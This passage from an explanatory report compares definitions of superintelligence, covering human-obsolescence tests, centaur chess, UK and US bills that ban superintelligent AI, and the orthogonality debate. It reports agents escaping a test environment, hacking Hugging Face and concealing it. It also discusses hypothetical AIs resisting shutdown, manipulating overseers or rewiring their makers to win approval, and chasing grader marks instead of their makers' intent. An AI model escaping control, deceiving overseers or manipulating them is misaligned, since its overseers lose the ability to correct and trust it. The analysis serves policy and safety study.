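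Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds their general score too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". This would exclude goals that nobody cares about, but it would keep both parks and roads and leave open how to weight them. The Planned Obsolescence post is more careful about its scope. Its author expects people to become worse than useless at any physical goal, such as mining ore or launching something into space, that one could explain to an alien who could then judge whether it had happened. An alien could count the city's trees and potholes, but not work out how many trees make up for a pothole.

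### The chief-executive test

Sam Altman has proposed a similar test based on jobs that consist largely of direction and judgement. In a December interview, Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025), he complained that nobody had properly defined AGI and offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "AGI" might have already "whooshed by"*, a system would qualify if it could do better than any person, "even with the assistance of AI", as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) uses a more general version, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

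Altman spoke more loosely in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" do a chief executive's job better than any executive, himself included, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. This is a prediction rather than a definition, because it allows for an early superintelligence that can't yet run a company.

Altman's definition compares a machine with a person who has AI, but he doesn't specify which AI. If the person has a weaker model, the machine could win and still benefit from human advice, so it could be superintelligent by Altman's definition but not by Genewein and colleagues'. If the person has the same machine, Altman's test becomes almost the same as theirs but harder to pass, because the machine has to beat the team rather than just match it. The person could always tie with the machine by accepting all its decisions.

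The three jobs also differ in how much they involve choosing goals. A board can set targets for a chief executive, though nobody can replay the same five years under a different boss to see who would have done better. A president spends much of the job choosing between goals that citizens disagree about. As with the city budget, someone must decide what counts as "a better job" before anyone can measure it.

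In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman also discussed being replaced by an AI, and said "Shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* lists society's preference for a human face among the obstacles discussed in the interview. If customers prefer to deal with a person, hiring a human figurehead would raise the company's profits without improving its decisions, so anyone measuring judgement has to exclude that gain.

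### Chess teams of humans and engines

Chess is the clearest case of human input losing its value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM refused him a rematch. *How To Become A Centaur* recounts that Kasparov began to wonder what a person and a machine could do together. In 1998 he played the first game of "centaur chess", in which each player uses a chess program, or engine, against Veselin Topalov, whom he had previously beaten 4–0. The match ended 3–3 because the engines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in tactics, according to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*.

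At the time, engines were better at calculating tactics and catching blunders, while people were better at planning further ahead and suggesting moves to examine. Later "freestyle" tournaments let several people and engines form a team. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers defeated teams of grandmasters who had better hardware. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, and a player needs 2500 to become a grandmaster. Kasparov concluded that managing several engines well could make up for being weaker at chess.

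*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that human–engine teams in the freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best engines playing alone. The engines were already superhuman, so they met an outperformance definition for chess. They did not meet the human-obsolescence definition at the time, because human partners still improved the engines' play.

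As engines got stronger, people had less to contribute. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises Kasparov's account, in which the human at first handled strategy and the computer handled tactics, but later the human mostly did "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted the overall plan. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues of conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. It found that once strong engines took part, skill at chess predicted the winner less well, and skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter.

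According to the Planned Obsolescence post, chess engines alone would now crush human–engine teams on the same budget. A team can draw with an engine if the human accepts every move the team's own engine suggests, which makes the human "pure deadweight". Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person in such a team an "asymmetric error channel", because the human has few chances to improve the engine's play and many to worsen it. Suppose an engine finds the single best move in 99 positions out of 100. A person who overrules it in five of the 100 can correct at most one mistake, and will replace at least four of the best moves with worse ones.

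Shoresh's simulations complicate this a little. He paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and a further component chose which of them to follow at each move. He found that the pair had a lot of potential, in principle, to outperform either program alone, so a weaker, more human-like player can still contribute something useful to a stronger one. But a network with no chess expertise learned to choose between them better than a human expert did. The human-like player was also a program, so if human-like suggestions help, engineers can build them into the machine, and living players again have nothing to add.

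Chess is an easy case for the definition because its rules fix what counts as winning, a game has a result within hours, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. Researchers cannot repeat a ten-year malaria programme that often to find out which initial questions work best. People may therefore remain useful in choosing research programmes long after they stop being useful in choosing chess moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi also expect human contributions to move to other levels, such as setting objectives, selecting tools and handling exceptions, even where people should no longer interfere with individual decisions.

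People still decide what kind of chess is worth playing. In the 2018 world championship, the players drew all 12 classical games, over more than 50 hours, and settled the title in faster tiebreaks. To many people, perfect preparation seemed to have killed the classical game. Magnus Carlsen, who won that title, later gave it up and turned to shorter games and to a format with random starting positions, which makes memorised engine analysis largely useless, as TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* explains. (This format is also called freestyle chess.) An engine can find excellent moves under either set of rules, but its strength doesn't show which set makes the better game.

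### Whether people would really be obsolete

Genewein and colleagues warn against taking the name "human obsolescence" too literally. They argue that even if people could contribute no further intellectual work, people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. They conclude that people would be far from obsolete, which is one reason they prefer their own definition.

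A defender of the definition can reply that knowing what you want is different from knowing how to get it. An architect would design a worse house without asking the client about her family and whether she minds stairs, but nobody thinks that having to ask shows a lack of judgement. Similarly, a superintelligence might still need people to tell it what they want after it had stopped needing their help to achieve it. On this reading the definition holds, although its name is misleading.

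The distinction is harder to keep when people don't yet know what they want. The client may not realise she cares about morning light until she sees a drawing of a dark kitchen. Many of the city's residents may form an opinion on parks and roads only after arguing about them at a public meeting. If the system organises that meeting and follows the residents' conclusions, it isn't clear whether the system is working alone or with humans.

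A system can almost always serve people better when it can ask them questions, so if "alone" means having no contact with people, it may never qualify as superintelligent. If the system may consult people without limit, "alone" can include a great deal of human judgement. A reasonable compromise would let the system ask people about themselves but not what to do. This works well enough for a house but badly for the city, because asking residents what matters most to them is nearly the same as asking them how to divide the budget.

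### Who could judge better ends

A more ambitious version of the definition would require a superintelligence to choose better goals than people do, as well as better ways to reach them. This would make it wiser than people in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would be hard to find anyone who could judge the comparison fairly.

Suppose the residents would give parks a weight of 0.6, but the system recommends 0.3 as the right weight. The budget that officials helped to write wins by 72 to 60 under the residents' weights, while the system's own budget wins by 75 to 66 under the system's weights. An outside panel could settle the dispute only by using its own weights, which either side could reject. Checking a proof is different because a checker can find a mistake without sharing the mathematician's tastes.

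A budget that scored 85 for parks and 95 for roads would beat both of the others on both counts, so everyone who wanted better parks and better roads would prefer it, whatever weight they gave to each. Some disagreements that seem to be about ends may exist because nobody has found such a plan, and a very capable system could end them by finding one. But eventually no available budget would improve the parks without making the roads worse, and the remaining choice would be about ends again.

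Hindsight is another kind of evidence, since people sometimes decide that their old priorities were wrong. If the city tried the system's weights for five years and most residents then preferred them, that would be a reason to think the system had chosen well. For many political decisions, this is about the best evidence available. It is still far weaker than proof, because people get used to what they have. Residents who had spent those five years with more parks might have come to prefer that. A persuasive system could also win approval without being right.

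Some philosophers believe that questions about ends have correct answers, regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, one way of weighting ends could be objectively better than another. A tester would still need a way to recognise the correct answer without relying on the judgement of the people or the machine in dispute. For now, a test can show at most that a system's choices look better by people's own standards, once those people have better information and time to reflect.

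### Ability and authority

Critics of the definition can also worry that people will treat it as a reason to let the system decide, when the claim that people add nothing to the system's decisions is only about ability. Altman's examples make this mistake easier because they are positions of power. A president has authority because citizens voted, and being better at the job doesn't give someone else the office.

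Altman doesn't accept the inference for society as a whole. Webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he argued that human control over the future must remain a basic condition of AI development, and that people should not surrender decision-making power to increasingly advanced systems. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman also want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, and to have safeguards in place before each increase. His position is consistent with his hope for an AI chief executive, provided that a human board can still set the company's goals and dismiss the AI.

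The uplift formula gives some support for distinguishing ability from authority. A low uplift shows that people can't improve the results as measured by a particular standard. It doesn't show who should set the standard, and the uplift may be low only because people set that standard. Whether people should defer to a system with better judgement is a separate question about oversight.

### A bar that rises as people improve

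Genewein and colleagues think the human-obsolescence definition is harder to meet than their own, and possibly much harder. The people on the team can use AI to become more capable, perhaps well beyond the level at which a machine would count as superintelligent by the main definition. A system meets the human-obsolescence definition only if even these people can't contribute anything useful to its work.

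People can also learn from the machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from the record of human games, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, whose play improved. As machines get better, the people who work with them may therefore be able to contribute more too.

In the malaria example, the system scored 60 alone and 75 with people. Suppose its successor scores 90 alone and 97 with researchers who have learned from it. The successor does far better alone than the earlier system did with human help, but it still has an uplift of 7. If human help kept raising the score, machines could transform medicine without ever becoming superintelligent by this definition. The definition is therefore a poor basis for a safety rule that has to take effect before machines become dangerous.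 It is more useful for judging whether a laboratory's researchers still improve on what the machine can do alone.

A tester could keep the standard constant by fixing what the human helpers know, much as Genewein and colleagues fix their experts' technology at 2010. But a system that no longer benefited from the help of 2010 researchers might still benefit from that of 2030 researchers. The tester would also have to stop the helpers from using a rival AI, since any improvement might come from that AI.

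The human standard that a superintelligence must exceed may not rise for long. Strong chess players have learned a great deal from decades of studying with engines, but when a human and an engine team up against another engine, the human still does best by accepting every move their own engine suggests.

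## Superintelligence defined by whether people can control it

Under control-based definitions, a system is superintelligent if it could defeat or escape the people in charge of it, whatever its test scores. Chess engines no longer benefit from human advice, but their owners can still switch them off, so they don't qualify. These definitions reflect the priorities of lawmakers worried about dangerous AI, who care more about whether people can switch a system off than whether it still benefits from their advice.

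The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill uses a definition of this kind. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told the Commons such a system would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

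### The UK bill's definition

Under clause 3 of the May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence must be able to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they carry out their functions. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition that Pinsent Masons quoted from the bill in September differs by one word, which doesn't seem to change its meaning.

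Clause 3 doesn't mention intelligence, and the draft defines an AI system very broadly, as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. That would include many spam filters. A program that could only break into military and police networks might therefore count as superintelligent, while one that outperformed every living scientist would not if it posed no threat to the authorities.

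Defining superintelligence this way has advantages for a law. Parliament would not have to decide which people a machine must beat, at which tasks, or which of its weaknesses to excuse. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system could become dangerous while it was still worse than people at many ordinary jobs. A definition based on outperforming people would leave that system out.

The definition concerns what a system could do to the state, not whether its developer controls it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment in the summer of 2026, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but nothing in that account suggests they could have overpowered the police or the army, so they would not meet clause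 3. A system that had always obeyed its developer could meet it if it were capable enough.

Sobel's earlier amendment was narrower. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Clause 3 has no equivalent of "autonomously". If criminals used an AI hacking program to shut down police communications, and chose the target and timing themselves, the program could arguably qualify as superintelligent even though people directed it throughout. That is hard to reconcile with Sobel's description of an entity in its own right. A court might interpret "its capabilities" as what the system can do without people, but the draft doesn't require this.

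The standard in clause 3 also depends on how strong the authorities are. If the police and the intelligence services improved their defences, a system could stop counting as superintelligent without changing. This is reasonable for a security law, because the danger from an attacker depends on the defender. But the dependence makes the definition a poor measure of progress in AI.

### Who directs the system

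It would be unsafe to test whether a system could defeat an army by letting it try, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors to superintelligence. Four of these are skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ordinary criminal can do the first three, but they count as precursors because the system can do them "independently", a term defined in clause 5(4).

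Under clause 5(4), a system has a skill independently if it can use that skill with only nominal human involvement, or with people supplying only resources, access or "execution at the direction of the system". The clause also covers any other case in which people lack meaningful direction or control over the steps that matter. Suppose an AI plans a fraud and tells an accomplice which bank accounts to open and where to send the money. The AI can commit fraud independently even though the accomplice performs every physical act, because the accomplice directs none of them. An AI that could write convincing emails but needed a person to choose the victims and work out how to move the money would not have that skill independently.

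Clause 6(3) applies a similar idea to AI research. The draft would make it an offence to pursue automated AI research and development, in which AI systems with "material autonomy" do a substantial part of the work. A system has material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

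Under the draft, an AI could therefore legally propose an entire research programme, as long as a person approved each stage in advance. The legality of OpenAI's planned automated researcher would depend largely on whether somebody approved its questions, designs and methods before the work began.

The second condition could apply to work that companies already do. OpenAI's engineers let a model keep optimising their chip design without reading its changes. The draft's list of AI research includes optimising hardware meant for AI, and clause 6(3) covers designs as well as objectives. The engineers had set the goal, but it isn't clear that they had approved the designs as the draft requires. If a British company did the same and a court interpreted the approval requirement strictly, the people responsible could face a life sentence.

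A careless manager might satisfy clause 6(3), which requires approval in advance but doesn't require the person approving to understand the plan. Clause 5(4) rules out "nominal or perfunctory" involvement, but only for the precursor skills. A scientist who approved every stage without reading it could therefore argue that the project was legal.

Clause 6(3) also differs from the uplift measure in the human-obsolescence test, because it protects people's authority over research whether or not they are better at directing it. A laboratory's scientists satisfy the clause if they approve every stage, even if they never improve on the AI's choices. If scientists at another laboratory only correct the AI's work at the end of each month, they could break the rule by acting too late, even though their corrections greatly improve the work.

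Under the draft, the government could still use test scores in enforcement. Ministers could set test thresholds as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a precursor skill had improved. They would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvements in these skills. If a company's work materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had failed to take proper account of the risk. A convicted company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order its models to be destroyed.

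### The US bill's two definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, in the same month. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control", but only half of the bill's definition of superintelligence is about control.

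*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes bringing down or weakening the US government.

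The word "match" makes the first part cover AGI as well as superintelligence. It might also cover some systems already on sale, since the summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match or how broad the range must be. The sponsors did not use the word consistently. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". After the sponsors unveiled the full bill on 23 September, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described a system that "exceeds" human ability. The summary's wording would ban a system exactly as capable as a person, but the wording in these two reports would allow it.

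Sanders connects the two parts of the definition with a prediction, asking Cappelletti whether people really want a superintelligence that, once smarter than humans, "could act independently of human control". If greater intelligence reliably leads to loss of control, a law can prevent that loss by banning systems smarter than humans. If it doesn't, the performance part of the definition bans some systems that people could have governed safely. The UK bill doesn't rely on this prediction, because it covers only systems that pose the threat itself.

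### Precursor traits and current models

The US bill also covers precursors to superintelligence, and most of the criticism concerns them. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of the six.

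Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and cited the sponsors' own words as evidence. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

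Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The bill would spare a program that only reads X-rays, but not a general model that can read X-rays and also hack into computers. Sanders's position suggests a more direct reply. He said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On that view, the bill is meant to affect today's best models, and the effect Schlangen describes is its purpose rather than a drafting error.

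That reply justifies a ban on building stronger models better than a ban on possessing present ones. Sanders and Casar also wanted a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair some models instead of destroying them. But unless the bill made an exception, an immediate ban on possession would make it illegal to keep a model while repairing it. The sponsors could fix this by giving companies time to remove a listed trait. They could also copy the UK draft's requirement that a system have the dangerous skill independently, though the ban would still cover models that already hack without human direction.

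Some supporters of stricter rules are unconvinced too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. But some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

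Other US proposals target self-improvement, which avoids having to decide exactly when a system becomes superintelligent. Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). In November Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. Under these proposals, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system was improving itself, not that it had passed a certain level of ability.

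Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed gathering evidence first. Their bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to disclose detailed information about advanced systems before deploying them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that the department would assess whether systems could reach superintelligence and study scenarios in which people lose control, and that it could recommend nationalisation. MIRI also points out that a company could still build and use a dangerous system internally before the disclosure rule applied.

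### Defining the danger into the word

The UK government has not adopted any of these definitions. On 26 January 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. On 3 February, Lord Leong answered another question for the government by saying that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, a standard that concerns performance and does not mention control (Hansard, 2026).

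The government opposed Sobel's bill in September, although more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was still considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law.

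Apart from the politics, a government has a good reason to hesitate over the definition, because people could mistake a choice of words for evidence that very intelligent machines are bound to be uncontrollable. Rough defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans, and treats it as an open question whether people could control one. Clause 3 almost settles that question by definition, since a system counts as a superintelligence only if it could overcome the authorities.

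ControlAI can reply that laws often define words for their own purposes, and that Parliament needs to identify dangerous systems, not settle the meaning of intelligence. That is a fair defence of clause 3 as law. But campaigners go wrong when they combine the legal definition with forecasts that use a different one. For example, a forecast that AI will surpass humans at most tasks by 2030 doesn't imply that an AI will be able to defeat the British army by then.

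### Microsoft and Meta

Some companies use names for the superintelligence they want to build that imply human direction. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, concentrates on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and works within limits rather than with a high degree of autonomy. In July of that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described "personal superintelligence", which each person would have and direct towards their own goals. He contrasted this with a centrally directed superintelligence that automates all valuable work.

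These definitions describe a product rather than set a test, because they specify who should be in charge of a system but not how capable it has to be. Sobel defines a superintelligence as something people cannot keep under control, whereas Suleyman makes control part of the design. Both could be right about the same machine at different times, since a humanist superintelligence that escaped Microsoft's control would stop being humanist without becoming less intelligent.

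Meta's version also shows that "human control" can mean control by different people. A personal superintelligence that did whatever its owner asked would be under one person's control. That control would not protect the police if the owner asked the system to disable the local police network and it was able to. Clause 3 would treat even an obedient system as a threat if the damage was serious enough to affect national security.

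### An adviser with no power to act

The definitions give different results when applied to one imagined system. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, with no network connection. Staff at a research institute type in questions and a printer produces the answers. Its advice on medicine, law, military strategy and every other subject is better than any team of experts could give, and experts who work with it can't improve the advice. It cannot send a message, spend money or copy itself. A committee reads each answer and decides what to do.

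| Definition | Is the adviser superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outperformance | Yes, for intellectual tasks | Its advice beats that of any team of experts |
| Human-obsolescence | Yes, as an adviser | Experts cannot improve its advice |
| Sobel's earlier amendment | No | It cannot act autonomously or escape oversight |
| UK bill, clause 3 | Depends on its readers | It threatens the authorities only through people |
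| US bill, performance part | Yes | It exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks |
| US bill, disempowerment part | No | It can plan but cannot execute |
| Microsoft's usage | Partly | It works within strict limits, but it isn't specialised |
| Meta's usage | No | It serves an institute, not one person's own goals |

The US bill would ban the adviser under its performance part, and probably as a precursor too, since good enough advice could greatly accelerate AI research or help someone design a weapon. A system can do both just by answering questions.

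Clause 3 is harder to apply. The adviser can't do much to the police or the army if the committee considers each answer carefully and rejects the dangerous ones, but it could attack them through the committee if the members would carry out any plan they received. Under clause 5(4), people who only carry out a system's directions don't count against its independence. That rule formally covers only the precursor skills, but the same reasoning fits here. The adviser's status would then depend on how easily it could persuade the committee. An adviser that surpassed everyone at persuasion might do this easily, so the condition that it has "no power to act" may not last.

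Now suppose an engineer connects the computer to the internet and gives it a bank account. The adviser's knowledge and reasoning stay the same. Under the outperformance and human-obsolescence definitions, nothing important has changed, but under clause 3 the system may have become superintelligent. A supporter of the bill would say this is the right result because the country has become less safe. A researcher who tracks AI progress would say that access to the internet and money does not make a system more intelligent.

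The opposite case fits clause 3 less well. Suppose the government finds the adviser's advice so good that, after a few years, ministers approve every recommendation without reading it. The adviser has arguably displaced the government in the exercise of its functions, which is one of the things clause 3 describes. But the clause also requires that the system be able to seriously damage national security as a result. If the advice is sound and the ministers could still take back their decisions, the adviser might never qualify, even though people had stopped directing the country.

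## Whether a superintelligence must understand human values and act on them

The sealed adviser could give ministers excellent advice only if it knew what they were trying to achieve, what voters would accept and what other governments feared. Many people conclude that any superintelligence would have to understand human values, and the case for this is strong. Some also conclude that it would act on those values, but that requires a further premise, which philosophers dispute.

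### The argument from excelling at everything

The argument starts from Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest:

1. A superintelligence is far better than people in virtually all domains.
2. Understanding what people value and intend is one of those domains.
3. So a superintelligence understands what people value and intend far better than people do.

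Anyone who finds this reassuring needs two more steps:

4. Anything that understands human values well enough will act on them.
5. So a superintelligence will act on human values.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold explain why the idea is appealing. For safety's sake we want machines that are ethically as well as intellectually superhuman, and machines that clever should be better than we are at finding out what is right. But they describe a "getting started" problem. People first have to tell the machines what to look for, but they are confused about their own ideals, and different communities disagree.

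"Understand" can mean three things in this argument: predicting what people will do, explaining it by what they value, or being moved by those values. A con artist can predict that a widow will trust a man who seems to have known her husband. He can also explain why, because he sees that loyalty to her husband matters more to her than money does. But her loyalty doesn't move him, and he takes her savings.

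Steps 1 to 3 show at most that a superintelligence could predict and explain what people value. A tester can check these skills by asking people whether they approve of something and whether they recognise their own reasons in the explanation. Being moved by the widow's loyalty is a matter of motivation, and the con artist wouldn't answer questions about her any better if he began to care about her. This is why Burnell and colleagues leave such motivation out of their tests of ability.

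### What "virtually all" leaves out

The word "virtually" weakens the argument because it allows a superintelligence to be worse than people in a few domains, and human values could be one of them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. A system is also more likely to be weak on values than on algebra, because developers can train it most easily where a computer can check the answers.

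A separate argument, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that anything that predicts people well or gives them good advice has to model their aims. A surgeon advising a violinist about a damaged hand needs to know that she would put up with more pain to keep the movement in her fingers. An AI that missed this would recommend the wrong operation and fail to predict which one she chose. The same kind of knowledge is useful in negotiating, managing staff and forecasting how a country will respond to a threat. A system without it would do badly in too many domains to count as better than humans in "virtually all" of them. Müller and Cannon (2021) suggest in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that even a superintelligent machine that only pursued a fixed goal would seem to need to understand other agents, their intentions and their ethical thinking.

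This argument has limits too. A machine needs only as much knowledge of people as its work demands, and one that proves theorems needs almost none. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to values. A shop's computer can predict that a smoker will buy another packet without any information about her wish to stop. A system trained to predict purchases might model people's weaknesses much better than what they care about. Good advice is harder to produce from such a model, because the smoker has to be glad of the advice a year later. A broadly capable superintelligence would still very probably be able to predict and explain human values, though neither argument makes this certain.

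### Any intelligence with any goal

The main objection to step 4 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in 2012. According to this thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. A chess player who buys a book of openings wants the book in order to win, and may want to win for its own sake.

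Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks an AI with such a goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. A system that is good at searching for plans can look for ways to cure malaria or to make paperclips.

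He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations are possible in principle. According to the thesis, understanding human values doesn't guarantee acting on them, but it doesn't follow that developers are likely to build a superintelligence with a terrible goal.

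The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, knowing what people value would never be enough to make a machine help them. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without acquiring beliefs of that kind, or have no close equivalent of beliefs and desires.

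Some goals seem irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this preference is irrational. He argues that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and therefore highly intelligent in the sense relevant to anticipating his actions.

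### Whether defying its makers would be incoherent

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks that stories about superintelligent machines with disastrous goals contradict themselves. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The AI is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it concludes that kindness might mean doing violence to people against their will. Loosemore argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested this, so it is odd to call a machine that suggests it superintelligent.

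One paper he criticises, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), compares a very powerful AI to a "Golem Genie" that follows its instructions to the letter. If its makers told such a machine to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm call the machine a "superoptimizer" rather than a superintelligence because people associate intelligence with honesty and other good qualities, which skill at achieving goals doesn't imply.

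Loosemore replies that the story requires a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI treats its conclusions as final even when it has evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities contained errors and that it had to cut some of its searches short. When its makers objected to the drip, it should take their objection as a sign of a mistake in its reasoning. He predicts that an AI with this contradiction in its design would notice the problem and rebuild itself to weigh many considerations together, as people do.

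Makers could also program the AI to check its plans with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that an AI with the goal of satisfying its makers might rewire their brains so that they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't check with them before the rewiring. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when a designer could easily give it a low priority.

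Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He held that the AI in these stories may know what its makers want better than they do and still have a different goal. The table shows how three AIs that understand their makers equally well but have different goals might respond when the makers object to the drip.

| The AI's goal | What the objection means for it | What it does |
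|---|---|---|
| As much pleasure in human brains as possible | The makers wanted something else | Continues with the drip |
| The makers' approval | The plan is losing approval | Stops, or changes the makers until they approve |
| Whatever the makers meant | The plan was a mistake | Stops and asks them what they meant |

Loosemore is right about the AI that pursues whatever its makers meant, because if they object to what it does, it has failed by its own standard. But the AI that pursues pleasure can know that its makers would object and still be meeting its own standard. It is no more incoherent than a con artist who knows that his victim would object.

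Bensinger also argued that the makers have to set the AI's goal at the start, when it is still too limited to understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it already has a goal and may have no reason to replace it. Telling it to adopt good values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because the makers still have to specify what counts as good.

The way companies now build AI weakens this objection. They first train a language model on a vast amount of text, so it can already interpret ordinary English when they train it to behave in particular ways. Developers don't have to define kindness in computer code, but they still have to make the model pursue what they meant rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as high marks from the people who grade its answers.

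### Two meanings of intelligence

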